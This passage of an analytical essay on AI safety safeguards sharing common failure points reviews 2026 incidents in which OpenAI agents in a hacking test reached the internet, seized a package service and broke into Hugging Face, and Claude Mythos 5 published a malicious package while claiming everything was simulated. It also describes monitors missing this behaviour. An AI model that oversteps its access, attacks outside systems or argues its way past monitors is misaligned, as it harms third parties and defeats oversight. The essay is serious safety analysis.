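OpenAI detected some of the agents' activity but didn't respond effectively. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. It rebuilt the service and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),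 OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

The slow response seems to have had a separate cause. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. That was a failure of communication among people and had little to do with the package service, so a reviewer shouldn't blame everything on one cause.

OpenAI argues that other safeguards would have helped. Its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and in preliminary experiments the setup it uses for ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But neither safeguard was protecting this test. Developers often switch off filters in such tests to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research. Reviewers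 should therefore count the safeguards that run in the most dangerous setting, which may be far fewer than those in the developer's customer products.

The report recommends security controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent". That is the right standard, and the incident shows how a company can wrongly believe it has met it.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The same outside partner built all four exercises, and in each one a configuration mistake left internet access open. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

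The mistake also interfered with a second safeguard, the model's own judgement. The instructions falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, which gave it a reason to think that the real systems it came across were part of a simulation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that none of this was real. Anthropic now asks its partners to tell models that they *should not* use the internet, rather than that they *can't*, and to check that each exercise has a solution.

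The configuration mistake only partly explains the incident. When Anthropic replayed it with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with early alignment exercises that taught models to accept failure when they met a legitimate obstacle, and one without. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and it looked only slightly worse in alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

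The audits before release also failed, because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar points out that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

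Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the earliest incident, from January. A second search covered about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious. Because Claude was reviewing Claude transcripts, the review has the shared helper problem, and METR's separate investigation will be a useful check.

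### Which monitors would have caught Claude

Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents through several of its monitors. A reviewer needs this kind of evidence because it shows which safeguards miss the same cases, though the replay was not a full joint test.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors that block sandbox escapes | caught | caught | caught |
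| Filters against hacking | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Filter on risky actions in Claude Code | denied 66% of actions | denied 7% | denied 55% |
| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | flagged about 1% of actions | caught, because the model wrote about the harm | flagged about 50% |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the new monitors in response to these incidents, so the monitors ought to catch them. The instructions for the exercise trigger the filters against hacking almost at once, but these filters would also block a legitimate exercise, which is why evaluators turn them off.

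The other two safeguards failed on different incidents. The filter on risky actions did badly with the internal research model, and the transcript monitor did badly with Mythos 5. This is modest evidence of real diversity. However, the transcript monitor can only flag an incident after it has happened.

The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 had the same cause as the attack. The model had argued itself into believing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this after reading the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent. But in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't written down that it was doing it. So a developer would do better to run one monitor that reads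 the reasoning and another that doesn't than to run two copies of either.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. This suspicion seems to have made the models behave worse, whereas OpenAI's models had behaved better when they suspected a test. A developer therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

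### One training system, many models

Some shared causes of failure lie in the systems a company uses to train all its models. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its system for training tasks.

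In April, Anthropic paused all changes to those tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems such as loopholes and faulty setups, and put them back only after repairing them.

A training fault shared by several models could make their reasoning less trustworthy and weaken every bet that depends on reading it. It could also make an older model a worse check on a newer one if both went through the faulty training. A reviewer should ask which models were trained in the affected runs and whether the developer has tested how readable their reasoning still is.

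### What a pause also stops

Both companies stopped some work after the summer's incidents. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

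Anthropic suspended outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its internal ones. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most of this work has since resumed, although some tasks were still waiting for review at the end of August.

These pauses gave the companies time to repair their containment, which is a strong argument for them. But a pause that stops evaluations also stops some of the measurements that other safety bets rely on, at a time when the developer has good reason to worry about a model. The developer should decide beforehand which tests can continue safely and what evidence it needs before restarting the rest.

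### What to do about a shared dependency

Once a reviewer has found a condition that several bets share, the developer has a few ways to respond, none of them free.

A developer whose bets all depend on one condition can add a bet that works when that condition is false, even if the new bet is less likely to succeed than the others. For bets that need a well-behaved model, the obvious candidate is containment that works however the model behaves. OpenAI has moved in this direction by training its most advanced models offline. The drawback is that some research needs web pages and software from outside, which is why the company had previously allowed indirect access. Building such defences also takes staff. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

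Keeping a method in reserve takes fewer resources, but the method becomes outdated unless the developer saves earlier versions of its models, keeps people who understand the method, and retests both the method and the reasons for leaving it out as models change. Anthropic, for example, set aside its alignment exercises for Mythos 5 partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. When it later trained a version with a wider range of these exercises, starting from the same point midway through training, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best. It also concluded that the exercises had not caused much laziness.

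Outside evaluators can reduce the dependence on the developer's own staff and models, but their access can come with restrictions. When METR and Redwood visited OpenAI, their researchers worked under escort on the company's own devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive material. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. METR's agreement with Anthropic looks more generous, since it lets employees share confidential information and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

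Bringing in outsiders can also create new shared dependencies. One outside partner built all four of the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic. If METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, a mistake in its methods could affect both companies at once. These risks are a reason to use several outside evaluators who work differently, rather than none.

The last option is a stopping rule. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would rightly have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it.

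But that rule depends on a monitor raising the alert, so it offers little protection if the monitors fail. A developer can tie a rule to the shared condition instead. For example, it could regularly plant misbehaviour in test models and, if its monitors catch less than 90 per cent of it, stop training more capable models until it has another way to watch them. While the condition holds, the rule requires little beyond the testing. When it is triggered, the delay and lost revenue can be enormous, so the developer will be tempted to change the threshold. Anthropic has already dropped its general pledge to pause. A promise is more believable if somebody outside the company has to approve any exception.

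### When correlated bets are the right choice

A developer might reasonably decide to do none of this, because the shared condition may be very likely to hold, the bets that depend on it may be much better than the alternatives, or other organisations may be working on the cases the developer leaves out. The bumpers essay argues a version of the second point, saying that success is not guaranteed but that the approach is "the best available option" if capabilities keep improving as fast as expected.

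Suppose a developer's existing bets all fail if a shared condition is false, and the developer can add one more project. A strong project would halve the remaining chance of failure if the condition is true, but do nothing if it is false. A weak project would have only a 10 per cent chance of working, whether or not the condition is true.

If the existing bets have a 30 per cent chance of all failing when the condition is true, the strong project is the better choice unless the condition is more than about 55 per cent likely to be false. The developer still has a lot to gain if the condition is true. But if its research goes well and that chance of failure drops to 2 per cent, the weak project becomes better once the condition is more than about 7 per cent likely to be false. The argument for accepting correlation gets weaker as the correlated bets get better, so a developer that settled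 the question a few years ago needs to look at it again.

Another organisation's method helps only if it is ready in time and the developer is willing to adopt it. A university's promising alternative is no help if the developer's own model causes irreversible harm first. Relying on others therefore makes most sense for a developer that would notice its condition failing and stop. It also requires checking that these other organisations exist and have enough money, since the leading companies published very few papers on some of the neglected approaches.

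Funding correlated bets can be a sound decision, but the bets still aren't backups for one another. A developer that funds them should say publicly that it has accepted the correlation, name the condition it is relying on, and give its estimate of the chance that the condition is false.
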